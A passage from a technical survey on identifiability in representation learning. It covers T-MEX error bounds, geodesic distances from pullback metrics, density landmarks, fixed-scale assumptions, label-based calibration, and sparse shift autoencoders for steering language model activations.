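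A perfect model need not score 0, because statistical tests make mistakes. Suppose each test wrongly reports a dependence with probability at most α, and detects a real one with probability at least β, its *power*. If V has K₀ zeros and K₁ ones, a model that matches V has

E[T-MEX] ≤ α·K₀ + (1 − β)·K₁.

For five factors and five matching coordinates, V has 20 zeros and five ones. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, a perfect model can average up to 20 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 errors. Yao and colleagues assume a separate sample for each test, but the bound holds without this assumption because expected error counts add even when the tests are dependent. They recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests share one sample, which reduces both false alarms and power.

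In the main simulation, one coordinate was supposed to contain only the first of three hidden factors. The simulation compared a well-trained model, a model stopped after 51 training steps, and a copy of the well-trained model contaminated with 0.2 times the second factor and −0.1 times the third. Each score is an average over 50 datasets of 4,096 cases.

| Model | T-MEX | R² for factor 1 | R² for factor 2 | R² for factor 3 |
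|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained model's T-MEX is 0.12, close to the 0.10 that the bound gives for two zeros and a test with full power. The model's R² for the other two factors is high only because the first factor affects them. T-MEX also tracked the bias in an estimated treatment effect more closely than R² did.

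Yao and colleagues also scored 2,400 classifiers of ant behaviour, using the video experiment described in "Reading causal structure and causal effects". Here T-MEX tested whether a classifier's prediction still depended on the chemical treatment once the true behaviour was known. Among classifiers with accuracy above 80%, those with a T-MEX of 0 were more accurate on average than those with a T-MEX of 1, and their estimated effects were less biased (p = 0.0047). The p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because it comes from a rank test that treats the classifiers as independent, although they all used the same videos.

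The bound applies only to the score of a good model. If the tests have little power, they miss a blended coordinate's dependence on the wrong factors, so the coordinate looks clean. With very powerful tests, a trace of another factor counts as much as an equal blend. For example, the contaminated model has a worse T-MEX than the barely trained one, although it predicts the first factor much better.

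The choice of test also matters. In the simulation, Yao and colleagues used the projected covariance measure, which compares averages, and estimated those averages by linear regression. For a strongly curved coordinate such as exp(2z), the averages need a flexible fit, or the test may report false dependences. Joshi and colleagues also found that T-MEX couldn't be calculated for very small samples. They judged that it lacked the second and third properties and only partly had the other two.

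An analyst can measure a leak by predicting the coordinate's normal scores from its own factor with a flexible curve, then adding the other factors and seeing how much more variance they explain. If the coordinate is z₁ + 0.5·z₂ and the two factors have a correlation of 0.8, z₁ alone explains about 96% of the variance and z₂ adds the remaining 4%.

### Comparing two fits without the truth

When the true factors are unknown, the analyst can apply two fitted encoders to the same new cases, match their coordinates, and score the pairs as before. If the coordinates are ẑᴬ = h_A(z) and ẑᴮ = h_B(z), then

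ẑᴮ = h_B(h_A⁻¹(ẑᴬ)).

If h_A and h_B are monotone, the map between the coordinates is too, so the same rank-based score is suitable. The coordinates from laboratories A and B have a Spearman MCC of 1 but a Pearson MCC of only 0.27. A reader who relied on the Pearson score would wrongly conclude that the laboratories had found different factors.

Comparing how well the two models fit the data can't replace comparing their coordinates. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* notes that theorems about agreement between models often assume exactly equal likelihoods, which practical models rarely have. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on language models showing that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar internal representations.

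Nelson and colleagues distinguish *statistical identifiability*, which means that repeated training gives the same representation, from *structural identifiability*, which means that the representation matches the true factors. They define both up to a class of maps and an error tolerance. Two encoders f and f′ nearly agree if some map h in the class satisfies

‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε,

where the left-hand side is the largest distance between the two representations over essentially all the data. This distance is in the units of the first encoder. For coordinates known only up to a monotone map, those units are arbitrary, so the analyst should convert the coordinates to quantiles in a shared sample before choosing ε.

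If two fits differ by more than the allowed maps, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both fits may have the same error. For example, two models that reproduce Darmois's construction with x₁ as the first coordinate will agree perfectly, even though x₁ mixes the factors. Agreement can also come from the design of the model instead of the true factors. Nelson and colleagues prove that some kinds of model give nearly the same representation on every run, up to simple maps, with few assumptions about how the data arose.

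Agreement can also understate accuracy. If two normally distributed coordinates each correlate at 0.9 with the true factor and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other is only 0.81. Comparing models with different architectures or training samples makes shared errors less likely, but it can't rule them out.

### A checklist

- **Class of maps.** Report which maps the theorem leaves open, and whether MCC uses Pearson or Spearman correlation.
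- **Null baseline.** Repeat the matching and scoring with shuffled cases, using the same numbers of factors, coordinates and samples.
- **Rank-based score.** For monotone maps, report MCC with Spearman correlation. If some factors have no matching coordinate, count them as zeros in the average. In a simulation, calculate it on independent factors as well as correlated ones.
- **Nonlinear fit.** On new cases, fit a flexible curve from each matched coordinate to its factor, and check whether other factors explain any of the coordinate's remaining variation.

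## Extra information that makes distances and magnitudes readable

A coordinate can pass all of these checks and still only put cases in order. To learn how far apart two cases are, an analyst needs information that depends on the factor's scale. Additive conjoint measurement uses a factor's effects on an outcome to identify equal steps along that factor. Scale information can also come from the units of the observed data, sharp changes in the factors' distribution, assumptions about the model, labelled cases, and pairs of cases that differ in only a few factors.

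### Borrowing units from the data

The decoder turns coordinates into data, and data often have units. We can therefore move gradually from one case to another and add up how much the decoded data change.

Let J(z) be the decoder's *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of each data value with respect to each coordinate. A tiny step dz changes the decoded data by J(z)·dz, which has squared length dzᵀ·g(z)·dz, where

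g(z) = J(z)ᵀ·J(z).

The matrix g(z) is the *pullback metric*. It brings the distance between observations, here ordinary Euclidean distance, back into the space of coordinates. A path γ(t) that runs from one case at t = 0 to another at t = 1 has length

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ·g(γ(t))·γ′(t) ) dt,

and the *geodesic distance* between the cases is the length of the shortest such path.

*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves that all equally good fits give the same geodesic distance. Suppose a smooth invertible map h turns Laboratory A's coordinates into Laboratory B's, so that B's decoder undoes h before applying A's. A path γ in A's coordinates then corresponds to h(γ) in B's. Both paths decode to the same data, so they have the same length. Every path in one laboratory's coordinates has such a counterpart in the other's,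 so the shortest paths also have equal lengths. The result holds even if h blends the factors, so it doesn't require a theorem that separates them. It does require smooth decoders that map different points to different data, have full-rank Jacobians, and cover the same set of possible data.

Angles and volumes also become readable. An analyst can count cases per unit of volume in the data, which gives a density that doesn't depend on the coordinates. The laboratories can also agree on an average case by choosing the point with the smallest average squared geodesic distance to all the cases. There may be several such points, but both laboratories will find the same ones.

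A distance has no sign, so the pullback metric doesn't show which end of a coordinate is high. It also doesn't make straight-line (Euclidean) distances in the latent space readable. Syrota and colleagues prove that these distances can be identifiable only if the decoder produces a flat surface. A curved surface, like the globe, can't be mapped onto a flat space without distorting some distances.

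Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, extend the result to encoders and to models with different architectures, training objectives and training data. They assume that the data lie close to one smooth, connected surface. Two laboratories can then match their coordinates without sharing any cases, by finding a map that preserves the geodesic distances and the distribution of cases. Only one map does this, unless the data have a symmetry. For example, if a ball is equally likely to be at any height in an otherwise empty picture, turning the picture upside down changes neither the distances nor the distribution, so the direction remains unknown. In their experiments, this method aligned image models with different priors and models of single cells trained on separate sets of cells, where using Euclidean distances failed.

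### A test with retrained models

If geodesic distances are identifiable and Euclidean ones are not, geodesic distances should change less when researchers retrain a model. Syrota and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured both distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. For each pair, they calculated the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the distance across models divided by the mean. It has no units, so it allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of distance.

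They ran the test on two datasets. For three classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, they used two coordinates and a decoder that met all their assumptions. For photographs of faces from CelebA, they used 64 coordinates and an ordinary variational autoencoder, whose decoder may map two points to the same picture. On both datasets, the coefficients of variation were lower on average and less spread out for geodesic distances.

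The paper reports p-values of 1.00 from one-sided t-tests whose null hypothesis is the paper's own prediction, that geodesic distances vary less. These p-values mean only that the tests didn't reject the prediction. The t-statistics, −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces, are better evidence, and their sign matches the histograms. If the null hypothesis had been equal variation, statistics of this size would have given p-values far below 0.001. Even those p-values would overstate the evidence, because all 100 pairs use the same 30 models.

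Low variation also doesn't make a distance useful. A distance that equals 1 for any two different cases would never vary, as Syrota and colleagues acknowledge, but it would not show which cases are similar.

Computing a geodesic distance takes much longer than computing a Euclidean one, because it requires a search for the shortest path. Decoders are also unreliable where training data are sparse, so Syrota and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight. *Curveball Steering* (2026) averages the pullback metrics of such an ensemble and adds a small constant ε to each diagonal entry to stabilise the calculation. The constant's contribution to a distance depends on the coordinates' scales, so the result is no longer exactly invariant. The effect could be large where changing a coordinate barely changes the decoded data.

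### Choosing a distance between observations

Geodesic distances depend on how we measure differences between observations. Suppose a factor affects blood pressure and temperature. Moving it from the 10th to the 50th percentile raises blood pressure by 20 millimetres of mercury, and moving it from the 50th to the 90th raises temperature by 2 °C. If one millimetre of mercury counts as much as one degree, the first step is ten times as long as the second. If we instead divide blood pressure by 10 and temperature by 0.4, their typical variation, the steps have lengths 2 and 5. Two laboratories that use the same weights will get the same lengths, but the data don't determine which weights to use.

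The distance between two pictures is usually measured by the difference between their pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that pixel distances match human perception poorly and are highly sensitive to changes people can't see. Comparing pictures by the internal features of a standard image classifier has a similar weakness, because tiny changes to a picture can alter those features drastically.

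A model without a decoder has no obvious source of distances. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) suggests training a classifier on the coordinates and measuring distances between its outputs. These distances reflect what the classifier was trained to distinguish. If it only separates cats from dogs, two very different cats may be almost no distance apart.

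Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, and that stating how one compares observations makes an analysis more transparent. Their argument is convincing for a single quantity, such as position in centimetres, but less so for pixels or mixed units.

### Lengths along one coordinate

A geodesic distance measures how much two cases differ overall, but we often want to know how much they differ in one factor. To measure that, we can vary that factor's coordinate while holding the others fixed, and add up the resulting change in the data. An elementwise map preserves this length because a path that changes only one coordinate before the map also changes only one after it. A map that blends coordinates does not preserve it, so this use of the pullback metric requires a theorem showing that the factors are separated.

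Suppose the data are the position of a robot's hand in centimetres, and the factors are the arm's angle θ, in radians, and its length r:

f(θ, r) = (r·cos θ, r·sin θ).

If r is 10 centimetres, turning the arm from θ = 0 to θ = 1 moves the hand 10 centimetres. A laboratory with the coordinate a = exp(2θ) sees the coordinate go from 1 to e². Since θ = ½·ln a, the hand moves 5/a centimetres per unit of a, and the total is

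∫₁^(e²) (5/a) da = 5·ln(e²) = 10 centimetres.

The laboratories agree, but if the arm is 50 centimetres long, the same turn moves the hand 50 centimetres. The length along the angle's coordinate therefore depends on the value at which we fix the other coordinate, so an analyst must report that value too.

The geodesic distance would not solve this problem, because the shortest path between two points that differ in only one latent variable can also change other variables. For example, if a 50-centimetre arm turns by 90 degrees, the hand travels 78.5 centimetres. The shortest path between the same two hand positions is a straight line of 70.7 centimetres, which the hand can follow if the arm shortens to about 35 centimetres halfway.

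If the mixing function is additive, f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), the data change with z₁ at the rate |f₁′(z₁)|, which doesn't depend on z₂. In the pictures of two balls, raising one ball changes the pixels at a constant rate if the background is plain and the balls neither overlap nor touch the edge. Equal lengths then correspond to equal changes in that ball's height. But these lengths measure pixel differences, and a larger ball changes more pixels per centimetre, so we can't use them to check whether the two balls moved equally far.

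### Landmarks in the density

A smooth map can flatten or create peaks in a factor's density, but it can't remove a jump. At the jump, the map divides the densities on both sides by the same slope, so an increasing map also preserves their ratio.

For example, suppose many lorries have devices that limit their speed to 90 km/h, and the density of speeds drops to a fifth of its value there. If a coordinate equals h(speed) for some unknown increasing function h, its density also drops to a fifth at h(90). An analyst who knows about the limiters can use this drop to find where 90 km/h lies on the coordinate.

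In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) use such jumps to separate factors as well. They assume that the joint density jumps at certain values of each factor, whatever the values of the others. If the density of loads also drops at a legal limit, the two jumps form a cross that divides the lorries into four cells, such as fast and light. A smooth mixing function may bend this cross but can't erase it. If the jumps line up with the coordinate axes of a fitted model, the model's cells match the original ones up to relabelling and reversal.

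The theorem requires at least one jump along each factor, no other jumps, a connected range, and some further conditions on the grid's shape. It doesn't require labels, environments, or independent factors. The analyst learns only which cell a case is in. Within a cell, a coordinate may still mix speed with load, so the theorem doesn't guarantee even the order of two cases there. It also doesn't give the cell's width unless the analyst knows the factor's value at both edges.

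Landmarks can also mislead if they come from how researchers chose the sample. A clinic that rarely admits patients below some level of severity creates a jump at that level. If another clinic has a different threshold, an analyst who treats the two jumps as the same severity will compare the clinics wrongly.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a training method called Cliff. In a smoothed estimate of the density, jumps become steep slopes, or cliffs. The method rewards models whose coordinates have a few sharp cliffs that stay in the same place when another coordinate changes. It also pushes each coordinate's distribution towards uniform, to keep the values from collapsing onto a few points.

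| Test | Score | Cliff | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated factors | MCC | 94.1 | 91.6 |
| Pictures of two balls | MCC, Spearman | 71.1 | 60.5 and 37.8 |
| Pictures of three-dimensional shapes | DCI disentanglement | 80.3 | 70.6 and 69.7 |

All scores are out of 100. Cliff scored highest in each test, but its result for the balls is still weak, since an equal blend of two independent normal factors scores 69. An additive decoder scored lowest on the balls, where it was at a disadvantage because they could overlap. For the shapes, Barin Pacela and colleagues used the disentanglement score itself to choose settings, which requires knowing the true factors. None of these scores directly measures the share of cases in the correct cell, which is the theorem's actual guarantee.

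The landmarks are also less certain in real samples, where a steep but continuous slope can look like a jump. A smooth map can make even a gentle slope steep, so an apparent jump is more convincing if there is an independent reason to expect one, such as a speed limiter.

### Assumptions that fix the scale

The identifiable variational autoencoder assumes that the factors' distribution in each environment u has the form

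p(z | u) = m(z)·exp( η(u)·T(z) − a(u) ),

where only the parameters η(u) and the normalising constant a(u) change between environments. T(z) is a list of functions of the factors, called *sufficient statistics*. As in the earlier proof with segments, enough sufficiently different environments determine these statistics up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this follows from the form of the distributions alone, without independent factors or a smooth mixing function.

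To see how this can fix a scale, suppose there is one factor, which is normal with variance 1 in two hospitals and has mean 0 in the first and mean 1 in the second. Then

ln( p₂(z) / p₁(z) ) = z − ½.

Changing from one smooth invertible scale to another leaves each case's ratio of the two densities unchanged. A laboratory that reports exp(2z) can therefore recover z, up to an additive constant, from the logarithm of the ratio. If we assume only that the factor is normal with the same unknown variance in both hospitals, we recover it up to an affine map. This gives an interval scale of unknown direction, so we can read ratios of gaps.

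A third hospital provides a partial test. If its factor is normal with variance 1 and mean 3, the log ratio to the first hospital is 3z − 4.5, which is a linear function of z − ½. If the variance is different, a z² term appears and the relationship becomes curved. Any laboratory can plot one log ratio against the other and look for a straight line.

But the line would be just as straight if the true factor were w = exp(z), whose distributions have the same general form, with T(w) = ln w. The data show that the environments differ in a simple way along T, but not whether T is the factor itself or some function of it. A freely learned T can absorb any change of scale, so the scale is fixed only if the researcher chooses T in advance.

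Xi and Bloem-Reddy remove the remaining ambiguity by freezing the factors' distributions. In the two-hospital example, let A be a map between two equally good fits. If both fits must use exactly the same two normal distributions, A preserves both densities. The slope of A cancels when we divide one by the other, which leaves

p₂(A(z)) / p₁(A(z)) = p₂(z) / p₁(z).

Taking logarithms gives A(z) − ½ = z − ½, so A(z) = z. This determines the unit, zero point and direction. One hospital would not be enough, because z and −z have the same distribution when the mean is 0. In general, K sufficient statistics require K + 1 suitably different environments.

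One environment is enough if the mixing function is *triangular monotone*. Such a function produces as many measurements as there are factors. The first measurement depends only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on, and each measurement increases with its own factor. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that only one solution remains if the researcher also fixes the factors' distribution, which sets their scales. If the researcher assumes only that the factors are independent, the factors are still separated, but each is known only up to its own unknown invertible map.

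This uniqueness can give false confidence. With independent factors, the solution is Darmois's construction on a chosen scale, so its first coordinate is a function of x₁ alone. If x₁ mixes both factors, the method returns a unique but wrong solution.

### When a fixed scale is only a convention

Suppose one laboratory fixes the two hospitals' distributions as normal with means 0 and 1, and another fixes them as the distributions that result from exponentiating those variables. Each model has exactly one solution, and both fit the data equally well. The first laboratory places three patients at evenly spaced values of 0, 1 and 2, while the second places the same patients at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. A theorem that guarantees a unique solution within each model can't show which spacing is the factor's own.

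Xi and Bloem-Reddy recommend publishing the frozen distributions with the results, so that others can reproduce them. Everyone can then use the same scale by convention, which helps with communicating results and tracking changes with one fixed model. But a claim that a treatment has twice as large an effect on severe cases as on mild ones is relative to that scale.

An outside reason can make the assumption more than a convention. For example, a factor that is the sum of many small independent influences should be roughly normal on the scale where those influences add up. The analyst should give this reason and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible distributions.

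### Labels in known units

Known values for some cases can fix the scale more directly. Suppose a coordinate increases with body temperature, and two patients have thermometer readings of 38 °C and 39 °C. Any patient between them on the coordinate has a temperature between 38 and 39 °C, whatever the shape of the unknown map. With 99 patients chosen at random for measurement, each gap between neighbouring readings contains 1% of new patients on average. A smooth curve through the readings gives more precise estimates, but they depend on the curve chosen. For patients beyond the highest reading, the analyst knows only that their temperature is higher.

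The analyst may also not know which coordinate tracks temperature. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, find the matching coordinate and its scale together. They replace each coordinate with p functions of it, such as pieces of a flexible curve, and predict the labels C from all of them. If Φ contains these functions for n labelled cases, and βʲ holds the coefficients for coordinate j, they minimise

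(1/n)·‖C − Φβ‖² + λ·√p·Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖.

The first term measures prediction error. The second is a penalty, called the *group lasso*, that tends to remove whole coordinates from the model. The coordinate with the largest remaining coefficients is the likely match. When there are several labelled factors, the method chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that this finds the right coordinate with high probability if the true relationship is strong enough and the penalty is set appropriately. The bound on the error in the coefficients halves when the number of labels quadruples, and it grows only slowly with the number of coordinates. They also give a version for arbitrary invertible maps, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit.

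The first guarantee requires almost uncorrelated coordinates. With one function per coordinate, every correlation must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The two laboratories' factors have a correlation of 0.8, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The method may still work. In experiments by Fokkema and colleagues, it worked well with few labels, even when the coordinates were not fully separated. But an analyst with strongly correlated coordinates should check the match on unusual cases, where one factor is high and the other is low.

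The labels determine what the new scale means. Thermometer readings give degrees, but if the labels are a doctor's ratings from 1 to 10, the fitted curve reproduces the doctor's scale, where equal steps may not be equal amounts of the factor. Errors in the coordinate pull the curve's predictions towards the average, which makes extreme cases look less extreme than they are. The calibration may also fail in a hospital with different scanners.

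### Sparse changes in language model activations

Pairs of cases that differ in only a few factors can also narrow down what the unknown map could be, if the data depend linearly on the factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The hidden factors are concepts, such as a text's language or the gender of the person it describes.

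One use for these concepts is *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the text the model generates. A good steering vector for language would turn English into French without changing anything else.

Joshi and colleagues assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that an activation vector v is a linear function of the concepts c, so v = Ac for some unknown matrix A. If two texts differ by Δc in their concepts, their activations differ by Δv = A·Δc, and the concepts that stay the same cancel out. A *sparse shift autoencoder* is trained to reconstruct these differences from as few non-zero coordinates as possible.

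Sparsity rules out coordinates that blend concepts. Suppose two texts differ only in language. If one coordinate encodes language and another encodes gender, one non-zero number describes the change. If the coordinates were instead the sum and difference of the two concepts, it would take two. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the sparsest perfect reconstruction recovers the changing concepts up to relabelling and rescaling. Several concepts may change at once, and we don't need to know which, but no two may always change together. The theorem also assumes that changes vary continuously in size, which seems doubtful for concepts with only two values.

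Let q_k be the decoder's vector for coordinate k, which tracks some concept j. Then q_k = λ·Ae_j, where e_j has a 1 for concept j and 0 elsewhere, and λ is an unknown non-zero number. Adding q_k to the activations gives

v + q_k = Ac + λ·Ae_j
= A(c + λe_j).

This changes one concept by λ and leaves the others alone. Doubling the steering vector doubles the change, so ratios of changes in the same concept are readable. Such ratios are not readable for a coordinate known only up to a monotone map. Since λ is unknown and may be negative, a researcher has to look at the generated text to learn which concept changed and in which direction. The model also has no common unit for different concepts, so a change of 1 in language can't be compared with a change of 1 in gender.

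Without the sparsity requirement, the theory guarantees recovery of the concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture, so adding one decoder vector could change every concept that varies in the data. Adding more of that vector would then make every unwanted change larger too.

In the main experiments, Joshi and colleagues used the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They compared their method with several ordinary *sparse autoencoders*, which learn sparse descriptions of the activations themselves rather than of the differences between them. The last column shows results for a *linear probe*, which is trained directly on concept labels.

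| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The scores are MCCs. The advantage is large for correlated concepts but small for most of the real datasets, where the labelled probe did better. The autoencoders also had as many coordinates as the activations had dimensions, so some of each score may come from picking the best match among many coordinates, and scores for shuffled cases would show how much.

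Joshi and colleagues also compared each steering vector with the true change in activations between texts that differed in one concept. Higher MCCs generally went with more accurate vectors. A vector learned from words about occupations to change English to French also worked well on words for household objects, where ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. However, adding more coordinates than there were changing concepts improved steering but substantially lowered MCC, so MCC is not a reliable guide to steering accuracy.

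These comparisons used the angle between vectors, which ignores their length, so they support the claim about direction but don't test whether doubling the vector doubles the change in the concept. In another experiment, the new method's vector made the model use female pronouns at a strength of 1, while a vector from an ordinary sparse autoencoder needed a higher strength. This is weak evidence of a better direction, because the strengths are comparable only if the two vectors have the same length. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that multiplying a vector by a constant only rescales its strength. It adds that two different vectors can have the same effect on the output, to a first approximation, if they differ only in directions to which the later layers don't respond.

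The readable ratios also depend on the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept follows a curve through activation space, a straight steering vector gradually leaves that curve, and doubling the vector may no longer double the change in the concept. *Curveball Steering* uses paths based on the pullback metric instead of straight lines. A researcher can check for this problem by measuring the concept in the generated text at several steering strengths, although the scale of that measurement must also be justified.
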